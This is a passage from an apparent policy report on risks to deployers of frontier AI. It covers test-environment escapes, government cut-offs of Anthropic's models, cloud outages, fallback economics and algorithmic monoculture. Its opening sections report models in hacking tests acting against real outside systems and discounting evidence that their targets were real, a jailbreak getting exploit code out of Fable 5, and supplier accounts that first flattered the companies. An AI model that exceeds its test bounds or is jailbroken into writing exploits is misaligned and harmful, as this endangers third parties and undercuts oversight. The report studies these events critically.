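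In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. All four cases took place in tests built by the same partner. Concentration can therefore also exist among the companies that test models, where one partner's mistake can affect many tests.

Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, caused the first three cases. Suppliers run thousands of such tests, so even failures this rare are likely to appear eventually. The UK's AI Security Institute found a much higher rate when it deliberately gave models internet access. In ten of 122 attempts at one exercise in late July, models acted against real targets, according to rud.is. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Meta and Google have also confirmed that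 their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

After Anthropic's July disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned deployers that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. That was reasonable then, but the later cases make a pattern much more likely because they involve four suppliers and a government tester that work in different ways.

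Anthropic admits that its security drive in the spring had overlooked tests, and those run by outside companies above all. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a set of practices:

- run the tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each one
- have the model try to break out first, under close supervision
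- check that the task can be solved
- tell the model which systems are off limits
- monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model goes out of bounds

A supplier can enforce such rules by refusing access to testers who break them. Nobody has similar power over the supplier.

### Who could demand an account

No public authority appears to have ordered the first disclosure of any of these incidents. A journalist's source exposed the Mythos Preview case, and the suppliers chose to publish the others.

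| Incident | Began | Who recognised it first | Supplier's public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview access | April | Somebody outside Anthropic | Investigation confirmed on 22 April, details on 14 August |
| Hugging Face | First signs in May, break-in in July | Hugging Face | 21 July, fuller report on 26 August |
| Anthropic's first three test cases | April at the earliest | Anthropic, in late July | 30 July |
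| Anthropic's fourth test case | January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September |

The EU's AI Act already required suppliers to report serious incidents, but the European Commission could not enforce this until 2 August, after both OpenAI and Anthropic had published. It sent formal requests to both companies after that date. California's SB 53 requires suppliers to report certain incidents to the state government, but not to customers. Since April, a group of trustees with a formal role in Anthropic's governance has been able to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, according to the policy's change log. By mid-August the trustees had not requested one, according to The Next Web.

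Deployers mostly learned of the incidents from news stories, company blogs and law firm bulletins. This worked fairly well for Hugging Face users, because the company told them what to do within days. Anthropic's customers waited almost four months for a proper account of the contractors' access. They lost nothing directly, but a bank deciding how far to trust Anthropic's control of its vendors would have wanted that account in April.

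The suppliers' early statements also tended to present them favorably. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity, but it did not mention the warnings of May and June, which became public in August. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, it had concluded that its models had discounted strong evidence that their targets were real, and that it should not have relied on the models' own stated beliefs. The suppliers corrected their accounts partly with outside help. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own report on OpenAI's incident, and METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four cases for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

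Anthropic removed one incident entirely from its 186-page Risk Report. A Claude model that Anthropic had asked to review the draft objected, saying the incident was among the most informative about how the company's models behave. The public has no other evidence for that assessment.

### Incidents that nobody reports

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful that Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it did not have to, on the presumption that it was not leaving out the worst. Readers cannot check that presumption, nor can they fairly rank suppliers by the number of incidents they publish. If one supplier has five incidents in a year, detects four and publishes all four, while another has 20, detects four and publishes two, the second looks twice as safe despite having four times as many incidents. A supplier that searches its records thoroughly, as Anthropic did after July,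 will also find more incidents than one that never looks.

This gives suppliers a reason not to search, or not to publish what they find. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have had the opposite effect, since it prompted Anthropic's search. But Anthropic had to be willing to follow, and a supplier in a weaker position might not have been. A duty to report would remove some of this penalty for honesty, because customers would expect every supplier to have incidents to report. It would not reveal incidents that suppliers had failed to detect. Anthropic concluded from the 11 months without classifiers that similar undetected problems were now more likely.

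Tips can reveal some of what monitoring misses, as happened in the Mythos Preview case. Anthropic's voluntary commitments include an anonymous channel for employees who suspect a breach of its scaling policy and an email address where users can report safety problems. Vendors' staff were the ones who could have seen the misuse in that case, but they do not clearly belong to either group.

The disclosed cases provide the least evidence about the theft of weights, because a skilled thief tries to leave no trace. A model that breaks out of a test leaves a transcript that the supplier can search months later, which is how Anthropic found the January case. Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections do not cover state attackers who combine several unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer can yet stop them, according to rud.is. OpenAI's models combined unknown flaws this way in July, and OpenAI expects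 other companies' models, including open ones, to become as capable soon. Criminals, whom ASL-3 is supposed to stop, may then be able to mount attacks that they could not have mounted themselves.

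## How US government orders cut off access to Anthropic's models in 2026

Deployers lost access to Anthropic's models twice in 2026, both times because of a US government order. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models after a dispute over military use. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched both off for everyone. The break-ins and misuse that suppliers disclosed that year did not interrupt their customers' services.

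### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive software security work.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent it, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect at once, and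 Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for all customers.

The administration feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards). The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Next Web reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials. Amazon is also Anthropic's largest investor and sells access to its models through its cloud, according to *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, a British newsletter from Information Matters.

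Anthropic disputed that the finding justified a recall. It tested other models on the same task, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every supplier would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

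Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others can easily repeat its test, and officials had at first given the company only verbal evidence. There was still a reasonable case for caution, because Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities. Three days after the release, nobody could be sure that a narrow bypass would not lead to a wider one. These risks justify a pause better than they justify a ban by nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

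### How the models came back

The government let Mythos 5 return first, approving access on 26 June for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The models had been available for three days before the controls, which lasted 18 days.

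In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company described what it had changed. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic made four commitments to the government as well:

- early access for government testers to models that advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards
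- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work with other suppliers on a shared voluntary standard for security and testing

Some of this continued work that was already under way, and the early access resembles the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409. But the circumstances suggest that Anthropic's agreement was not fully voluntary. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement only after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The government can evidently use export controls to get promises from a supplier much faster than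 it did through the White House pledges. But the two sides negotiated in private, and customers had no say in terms that affected them, such as the stricter classifier.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same. An agreed scale might have given the two sides a concrete basis for discussion in June, but officials could still have acted even if a technique scored low.

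### What deployers lost

Once Fable 5 was disabled, any program that called it by name would have failed until someone switched it to another model. Anthropic's other models kept working, and Opus 4.8 was the natural replacement.

Finding every program that used Fable 5 could be harder than replacing it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their software for model names, aliases and routing rules that still led to either model. It thought the order mattered most to companies whose software adopts the newest model automatically. A bank could have been affected without knowing it if the vendor of its customer-service tool had moved to Fable 5 that week. Greenberg Traurig also warned that companies switching models might have to recheck customer contracts, data rules and validation procedures.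 A regulated business might need longer for this than the 18 days the controls lasted.

Buying through a second cloud provider did not protect customers, because Fable 5 also became unavailable on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic restored access on its own platform first.

The damage was probably small, because almost nobody can test a model, build on it and come to rely on it within three days. Information Matters exaggerated when it wrote that every British organisation running on Claude had its access switched off, because customers on older Claude models kept theirs. Those who had moved to Fable 5 lost only its advantage over Opus 4.8. The episode therefore doesn't show what would happen to hospitals or banks if a model they had used for a year became unavailable on a Friday evening.

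The order shows that the US government can cut off access to a supplier's models. According to Greenberg Traurig, it was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. It relied on existing powers, which are not limited to new models. An order covering a supplier's whole range would have removed the fallback along with the model it was meant to replace.

A second American supplier might not have helped either. In late June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a couple of dozen government-approved partners. Officials cleared them for general release on 9 July, after twelve days, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). For several days, therefore, most customers could use neither company's newest models. Both companies' older models remained available, but political restrictions had affected two competing suppliers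 at once, as a shared technical fault would.

### The Pentagon and two forbidden uses

The dispute behind the February order began with a two-year contract, worth up to $200 million, that the Pentagon gave Anthropic in July 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The contract prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

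That autumn the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

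Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal label came in a letter dated 3 March.

Agencies that had no dispute with Anthropic lost access to Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Claude. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services instructed staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which a deployer would normally want to do before losing its supplier.

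### How long replacement took

On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. The removal seems to have taken longer. In late September, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) described the department as still entitled "to continue to remove" Claude. It is unclear how much of the delay was technical, because Lin had temporarily blocked parts of the government's action earlier in the year.

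The Pentagon does not appear to have published what it cost to replace Claude, but several facts suggest that the work was difficult. Vetting Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance had taken 18 months, three times as long as the phase-out, so only a supplier that already held a similar clearance could have taken over all of Claude's work in time. Cloud providers and the department also test each new model before approving it for operations. Although Hegseth called Anthropic a danger to national security and said the department had many other vendors to choose from, he required the company to keep supplying the department for up to six months.

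Anthropic's losses are better documented, but the only source is Anthropic itself. The company told the appeals court that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

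| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Main reason | The government was punishing criticism and had no real evidence of a sabotage risk | Claude's restrictions could block tasks the military needs, whatever Anthropic's motives |
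| Later position | Still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was open in November |

Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. By then, government lawyers were claiming a much narrower ban than he had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing military software. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the appeals ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

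### Was Anthropic a supply chain risk?

The Pentagon's better argument is that a military should not depend on a supplier that sets conditions on how it fights. Its negotiator, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company in real time to ask. The appeals judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because a refusal at a critical moment does the same harm whatever the reason.

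Justice Department lawyers also argued that the models were so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them, Fortune reported. The difficulty is real, since ordinary tests would probably miss a hidden backdoor. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model of its kind.

Anthropic argues that Congress wrote these laws to guard against saboteurs. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries. In her appeals court dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the 2018 law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic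 as supply chain risk* (2026). The government's conduct is also hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the military, and on 4 March Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

The Pentagon had good reason to change suppliers, and even Lin wrote that it was free to choose whichever it liked. The case for the label is much weaker, because ending the contract would have solved the department's problem without threatening Anthropic's other business. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, also points out that the department chose a rarely used law over ordinary procurement channels.

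The label could also weaken voluntary standards. If a supplier can be labeled a security risk because of the limits it sets on its models, suppliers have a reason to promise fewer limits, or to keep them vague enough to drop in a negotiation.

### Britain asks what losing access would cost

Foreign governments had more reason to worry about the June order than about the Pentagon's dispute. The European Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partner countries. Britain asked for an exemption, but White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of one, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. British users received no exemption, although the British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

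In July, the House of Commons science committee warned that researchers could lose access to important technology "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). In August, the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. The business department was to estimate the economic damage within weeks, and officials also wanted to know the risks to cybersecurity. A government source told the Financial Times that even a few weeks without new models would hurt the economy.

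The government does not appear to have published the result. A useful estimate would have to separate two losses of very different sizes. A business that goes without the newest model for a few weeks, as in June, loses whatever that model adds to the previous one. If every American model became unavailable, services that depend on them would stop until someone rebuilt those services.

Cybersecurity may be the more urgent problem, because a delay of weeks matters more when attackers are also using the new models. The law firm CMS cites a Reuters report that many large British banks still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos models in the summer, while a select group that included American institutions had access.

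Officials had further cause for concern in the autumn, when Britain's access to American models changed twice in about six weeks without a decision of its own. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only to vetted American organisations, and the AI Security Institute did not get to test it first. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their next models from the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites reports in The Telegraph that the White House had reversed its decision to block British testers by mid-October.

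Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found some encouragement in the June episode. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so the order took the models away from American customers too, which presumably made the order harder for Washington to sustain. That protection may not last, because Mythos 5.1 showed that a supplier can limit a model to American organisations from the start, and Greenberg Traurig was already advising companies to find out which of their users were foreign nationals. Martin also warned that the United States could use access to AI as leverage.

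### The University of Surrey's proposals

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue in a white paper that Britain cannot realistically compete with the United States and China in training frontier models. Their proposals, summarised in the university's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), aim to limit the harm if Britain loses access. They want Britain to run frontier models on its own soil, account for loss of access in national risk registers and procurement terms, and negotiate guarantees with other governments. They also recommend investing in skills and in what a mid-sized country can afford, and continuing to spend on basic security.

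The Pentagon's experience supports running models locally. Anthropic supplied versions of Claude that ran on systems belonging to the department or its contractors, and after delivery it could not alter them or shut them down. The department could therefore keep using Claude for months after falling out with Anthropic, whereas Fable 5's customers lost their model the same evening. But a British copy would need the supplier's consent, and probably the US government's as well, because sending the weights abroad would more clearly be an export than answering questions over the internet. Each extra copy would also increase the risk of theft.

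Guarantees between governments would help most against sudden changes, since a treaty could require notice. They would do little to restrain a president who considered access a matter of national security. Britain's failure to get even an exemption in June suggests it has limited bargaining power.

Open-weight models are an obvious alternative, but Woodward and Rogoyski see a political weakness in them too. Washington has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States. If it asked its allies to do the same, an ally's main supply and its fallback would both depend on one government's decisions.

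The paper's advice about basic security is probably its most reliable, since it holds whatever the US government does. The AI-assisted attacks that the paper reviews exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that fixing these weaknesses in critical infrastructure buys more protection per pound today than training a British model.

In October, the British government's Council for Science and Technology warned that the country could become a "high-value AI customer" with little influence over the technology. According to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026), the council recommended keeping access to the most advanced foreign systems while exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services. ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint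 for UK AI leadership* reports that a taskforce backed by Microsoft, Cisco and BT proposed that the government require fallbacks for public services that rely on hosted frontier models, starting with healthcare. Fallbacks would cost much less than a national model and would also help in ordinary outages, but they would give less protection if they too were American services.

### Concentration in one country

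Market concentration is usually measured by company, but this market looks far more concentrated when measured by country. On Menlo Ventures' figures, the concentration index by company is at least 4,070. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American and together have 95 per cent of the spending, so the index by country is at least 95², or 9,025. Dividing work among all three protects a deployer if one company fails, but the US government can restrict them all.

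Technical security standards do not address the risk that a government order will cut off access to a model. A supplier that met SL5 would still have to obey an export-control order, and the recovery plan that the British code requires would not help if restoring the service were illegal. Anthropic had met demanding standards before the Pentagon acted against it. In 2025 Claude received the highest levels of American cloud-security authorisation for unclassified government work, and the Pentagon identified no supply chain risk in the company before March 2026.

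Moving to a supplier in another country would change which government could cut off access. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that Britain has similar export-control powers under a 2002 law, and the European Commission can order a supplier to withdraw a model from the EU market. Governments need some such power because a model can turn out to be dangerous after release.

The rules that would help deployers are therefore rules for governments. They would cover who may order a cut-off, what reasons they must give, how quickly a customer or supplier can appeal, and how much notice existing users get. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, but the order of 12 June gave foreign customers no time, and no US law guarantees them any under a future order.

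## Outages and errors that spread through a shared model

Government orders rarely cut off access to a model. Suppliers and cloud providers interrupt their own services far more often, usually by accident during routine maintenance. Deployers can prepare for these outages by keeping a fallback supplier, but a fallback helps much less when a model keeps running and gives thousands of deployers the same wrong answer.

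### Five outages

The table covers five outages from 2025 and 2026. Each duration runs from the first problems to full recovery, so most customers lost less time than the listed duration.

| Date | Where the fault was | Duration | Cause | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 June 2025 | OpenAI | 15 h 24 min | Routine server update | At worst, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests |
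| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare, a network company | 5 h 46 min | Oversized settings file | ChatGPT's website and, reportedly, Claude |
| 9–10 March 2026 | Azure, Microsoft's cloud | 20 h 12 min | Settings that the running software did not support | GPT-5.2 in seven regions |
| 23 July 2026 | A provider of infrastructure to OpenAI | 6 h 42 min | Faulty network maintenance | ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex, for some users |
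| 3 September 2026 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and OpenAI | 3 h 37 min at SpaceXAI | Only partly explained | Grok, Claude and ChatGPT |

The June 2025 outage began when a daily update restarted the network software on the servers that run OpenAI's models. The restart conflicted with another program and erased the servers' network routes, so the machines still worked but nothing could reach them. OpenAI had no emergency tool for restoring the connections, and its engineers had to reinstall the system on the affected machines.

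Microsoft normally releases changes in stages so that faults show up early. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the first stages of the GPT-5.2 update contained too few running copies of the model to reveal the problem, and the update had reached the whole fleet before anyone saw the harm. The failed requests also returned an error code that normally means the customer made a mistake, so Microsoft took 59 minutes to notice. An automatic fallback that responded only to server errors would have missed these first errors too.

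Microsoft's other GPT models kept working, so a deployer could have switched models without switching suppliers, but that is not always possible. Later in March, for example, a network fault inside Anthropic's infrastructure disrupted Opus 4.6 for more than nine hours and Sonnet 4.6 for a shorter time (Anthropic, *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6*, 2026).

Deployers often respond to errors by sending the same request again. When a quarter of requests fail at random, three attempts reduce failures to under 2 per cent. But retries also add load to a system that is already failing. In September 2026 Microsoft cleared a store of temporary data in one Swedish region at the busiest time of day. Traffic to an internal service rose to about 20 times its normal level, retries added more, and automatic health checks kept restarting machines that were merely overloaded. Azure's AI services in the region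 failed intermittently for almost six hours.

### One fault, several suppliers

Cloudflare carries traffic for about 20 per cent of the world's websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). One of its products estimates whether a person or a program sent each request, using a file that Cloudflare sends to all its machines every few minutes. A change to a database's permissions doubled the size of this file, which exceeded a limit and crashed the software that routes traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). At first only part of the database had the change, so good and bad files went out at random. The network repeatedly recovered and failed again, and the engineers suspected an attack.

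ChatGPT's website was largely unusable for about three hours, but OpenAI (2025) found that the API and mobile apps worked normally throughout. Staff who used ChatGPT in a browser therefore lost access, while a bank's customer-service tool that called the API would have kept running. Cloudflare in turn depends on other companies, which is another case of hidden concentration. In June 2025, a failure at Google Cloud disrupted some Cloudflare services, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes.

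OpenAI's (2026) report on the July 2026 outage does not name the infrastructure provider, but it was almost certainly Microsoft. *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) summarises Microsoft's own review, which gives the same cause as OpenAI's report and the same start time, to the minute. Maintenance software had removed network routes from more devices than intended, cutting off traffic into and out of a whole region. Barua, whose company sells outage monitoring, found 19 other online services that reported problems because of the outage, 16 of which still had open incidents after Azure had recovered. OpenAI took an hour and three quarters longer to recover than Azure, partly because the provider's automatic protection against floods of hostile traffic had begun dropping traffic in other regions.

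The overlap on 3 September 2026 is harder to explain. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that it was unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to be down at the same time. Grok failed first, after an outage at SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis. The company apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic may be one of them, because it had arranged to rent all the capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Anthropic attributed Claude's errors that morning only to infrastructure problems.

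ChatGPT failed more than an hour after Grok. Some users guessed that people switching from services already down had overloaded it, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, no supplier had linked the incidents. The coding tool Cursor also had problems, which it blamed on Grok and Claude, even though it offers models from several suppliers, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Using several suppliers protects a product only if each can take over the others' work.

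### How much a fallback supplier helps

If two suppliers are each down for a fraction q of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once for q² of the time. With q at 0.5 per cent, each supplier is down for about 44 hours a year, and both are down at once for about 13 minutes.

The September outages show why independence is a generous assumption. Let β be the share of each supplier's downtime that comes from causes affecting both. Engineers use the same method to assess backup equipment in nuclear power stations. The fraction of time when both suppliers are down is then approximately

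βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If a tenth of downtime has a shared cause, the result is 0.0005 from shared failures plus 0.00002 from separate failures that happen to overlap, or about 4.6 hours a year.

| Share of downtime with a common cause (β) | Both suppliers down, per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |
| 85% | 37 hours |

Even if the two suppliers share 10 per cent of their downtime, the fallback removes about nine tenths of the total. Almost all the remaining downtime comes from shared failures, so a third supplier exposed to the same causes would remove only another 11 minutes a year. A deployer would gain more by choosing a second supplier that relies on a different cloud and network.

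Nobody publishes β, but a week of outages at OpenAI suggests it could be high for suppliers that use the same cloud. OpenAI had outages on 19, 21, 23 and 25 July 2026 totalling 9.6 hours, more than a fifth of the 44 hours the calculation allows per year. Maintenance of the underlying infrastructure set off the first three, including an hour-long outage on the 19th and failed logins on the 21st. These three made up 85 per cent of the outage time, and a fallback in the same data centres might have failed in many of those hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the last outage to its own settings, where an automated system restored a faulty change that engineers had reversed.

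The formula also assumes that switching is instant. If the 44 hours consist of 22 two-hour outages, and a deployer needs ten minutes to notice each one and switch, it loses about 3.7 hours a year to switching. That is nearly as much as it loses to shared failures at a β of 10 per cent.

The formula's least realistic assumption is that the second supplier has enough capacity for every customer. According to Menlo Ventures, Anthropic's share of business spending on API access is about 1.8 times OpenAI's. If spending roughly tracks traffic and all of Anthropic's customers moved to OpenAI at once, OpenAI's load would rise to about 2.8 times its normal level. A fallback that works when one bank tests it while traffic is low could therefore fail when every bank needs it. Reserving capacity in advance would help, but it adds a monthly cost.

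### The cost of being ready to switch

A bank must do much of the work of adopting a new supplier before it can send the first real question. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), written by an employee of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, lists the checks that come before any internal test, including a security assessment, due diligence on the supplier, an agreement on data handling, and access controls. Banks often have no existing contract with the companies that could give them access to a model.

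Hudson proposes narrowing the field with public test results before starting the expensive checks. The method combines 452 benchmarks into scores for 38 areas of banking and gives more weight to tests that still distinguish between the best models. A bank could use these scores to draw up a shortlist of fallback suppliers cheaply, though Hudson says they cannot replace the bank's own evaluation. The bank then has to rewrite its instructions for the new model and repeat the tests whenever either supplier changes its model.

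Whether a fallback is worth the money depends mostly on the cost of an hour's outage. With β at 10 per cent, a fallback prevents about 39 hours of outage a year. If it costs $200,000 a year to keep ready, it pays for itself when an hour's outage costs more than about $5,100. That is plausible for fraud checks at a large bank but unlikely for a tool that summarises meetings. A deployer can also send perhaps 5 per cent of its ordinary traffic to the second supplier all the time, which costs little and quickly shows when the fallback has stopped working.

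A supplier's faulty update or network failure would not affect an open-weight model running on the deployer's own machines, and the supplier cannot withdraw the model. Hugging Face used one in July to investigate its break-in when commercial models refused to help. Open-weight models are also now only slightly less capable than closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and the best American one about six months behind. Customers asking about card payments would probably not notice the difference. It would matter more for agents that work alone for hours, because small errors accumulate.

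The larger obstacle is hardware. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per weight. It needs a server with several expensive AI chips, which would sit idle for most of the year if used only as a fallback. Renting the chips only during an outage is cheaper, but other deployers would be trying to rent them at the same time, perhaps from the same cloud provider that had just failed. A more realistic plan for many deployers is a smaller open-weight model that handles the simplest requests and passes the rest to staff.

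### When the service runs but the answers are wrong

A shared model can also cause harm without an outage. In August 2025 Anthropic began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose, which lowered the quality of the answers. In the worst hour, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic's own tests did not detect the problem, and the company began releasing a fix about a month after the fault appeared. Because the faulty service stayed up, a deployer whose fallback switched on only when requests failed would have kept using it all that time.

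Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model. One risk is that they all repeat its mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that firms can all end up making worse decisions than before, even when each is right to adopt a more accurate model.

An invented example shows how this happens. Two banks each hire one analyst from the same three applicants, two good and one weak. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining applicant on its list. A human recruiter ranks the weak applicant first 10 per cent of the time and second 30 per cent of the time. A screening model makes these mistakes less often, ranking the weak applicant first 7 per cent of the time and second 26 per cent. Recruiters at the two banks make their mistakes independently, but if both banks use the same model,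 they get the same list. The table shows a bank's chance of hiring the weak applicant.

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bank uses a recruiter | 16.25% | 16.6% |
| Bank uses the model | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Each bank does better with the model whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each bank's chance of a bad hire rises from 16.25 to 16.5 per cent. The loss comes from the bank that chooses second. When the weak applicant is second on a shared list, that bank is certain to hire them, whereas a recruiter with a separate list might have preferred the remaining good applicant. The loss here is tiny, and the theorem shows only that such losses are possible. If the model were much more accurate than the recruiters, both banks would gain.

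Errors in a shared model may harm the people it assesses more than the firms that use it. Suppose that three lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, one good applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all three. If they use the same model in the same way, one in ten cannot get a loan from any of them. Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured this effect by dividing the actual rate of universal failure by the rate that independent errors would produce. In this example the ratio is 100.

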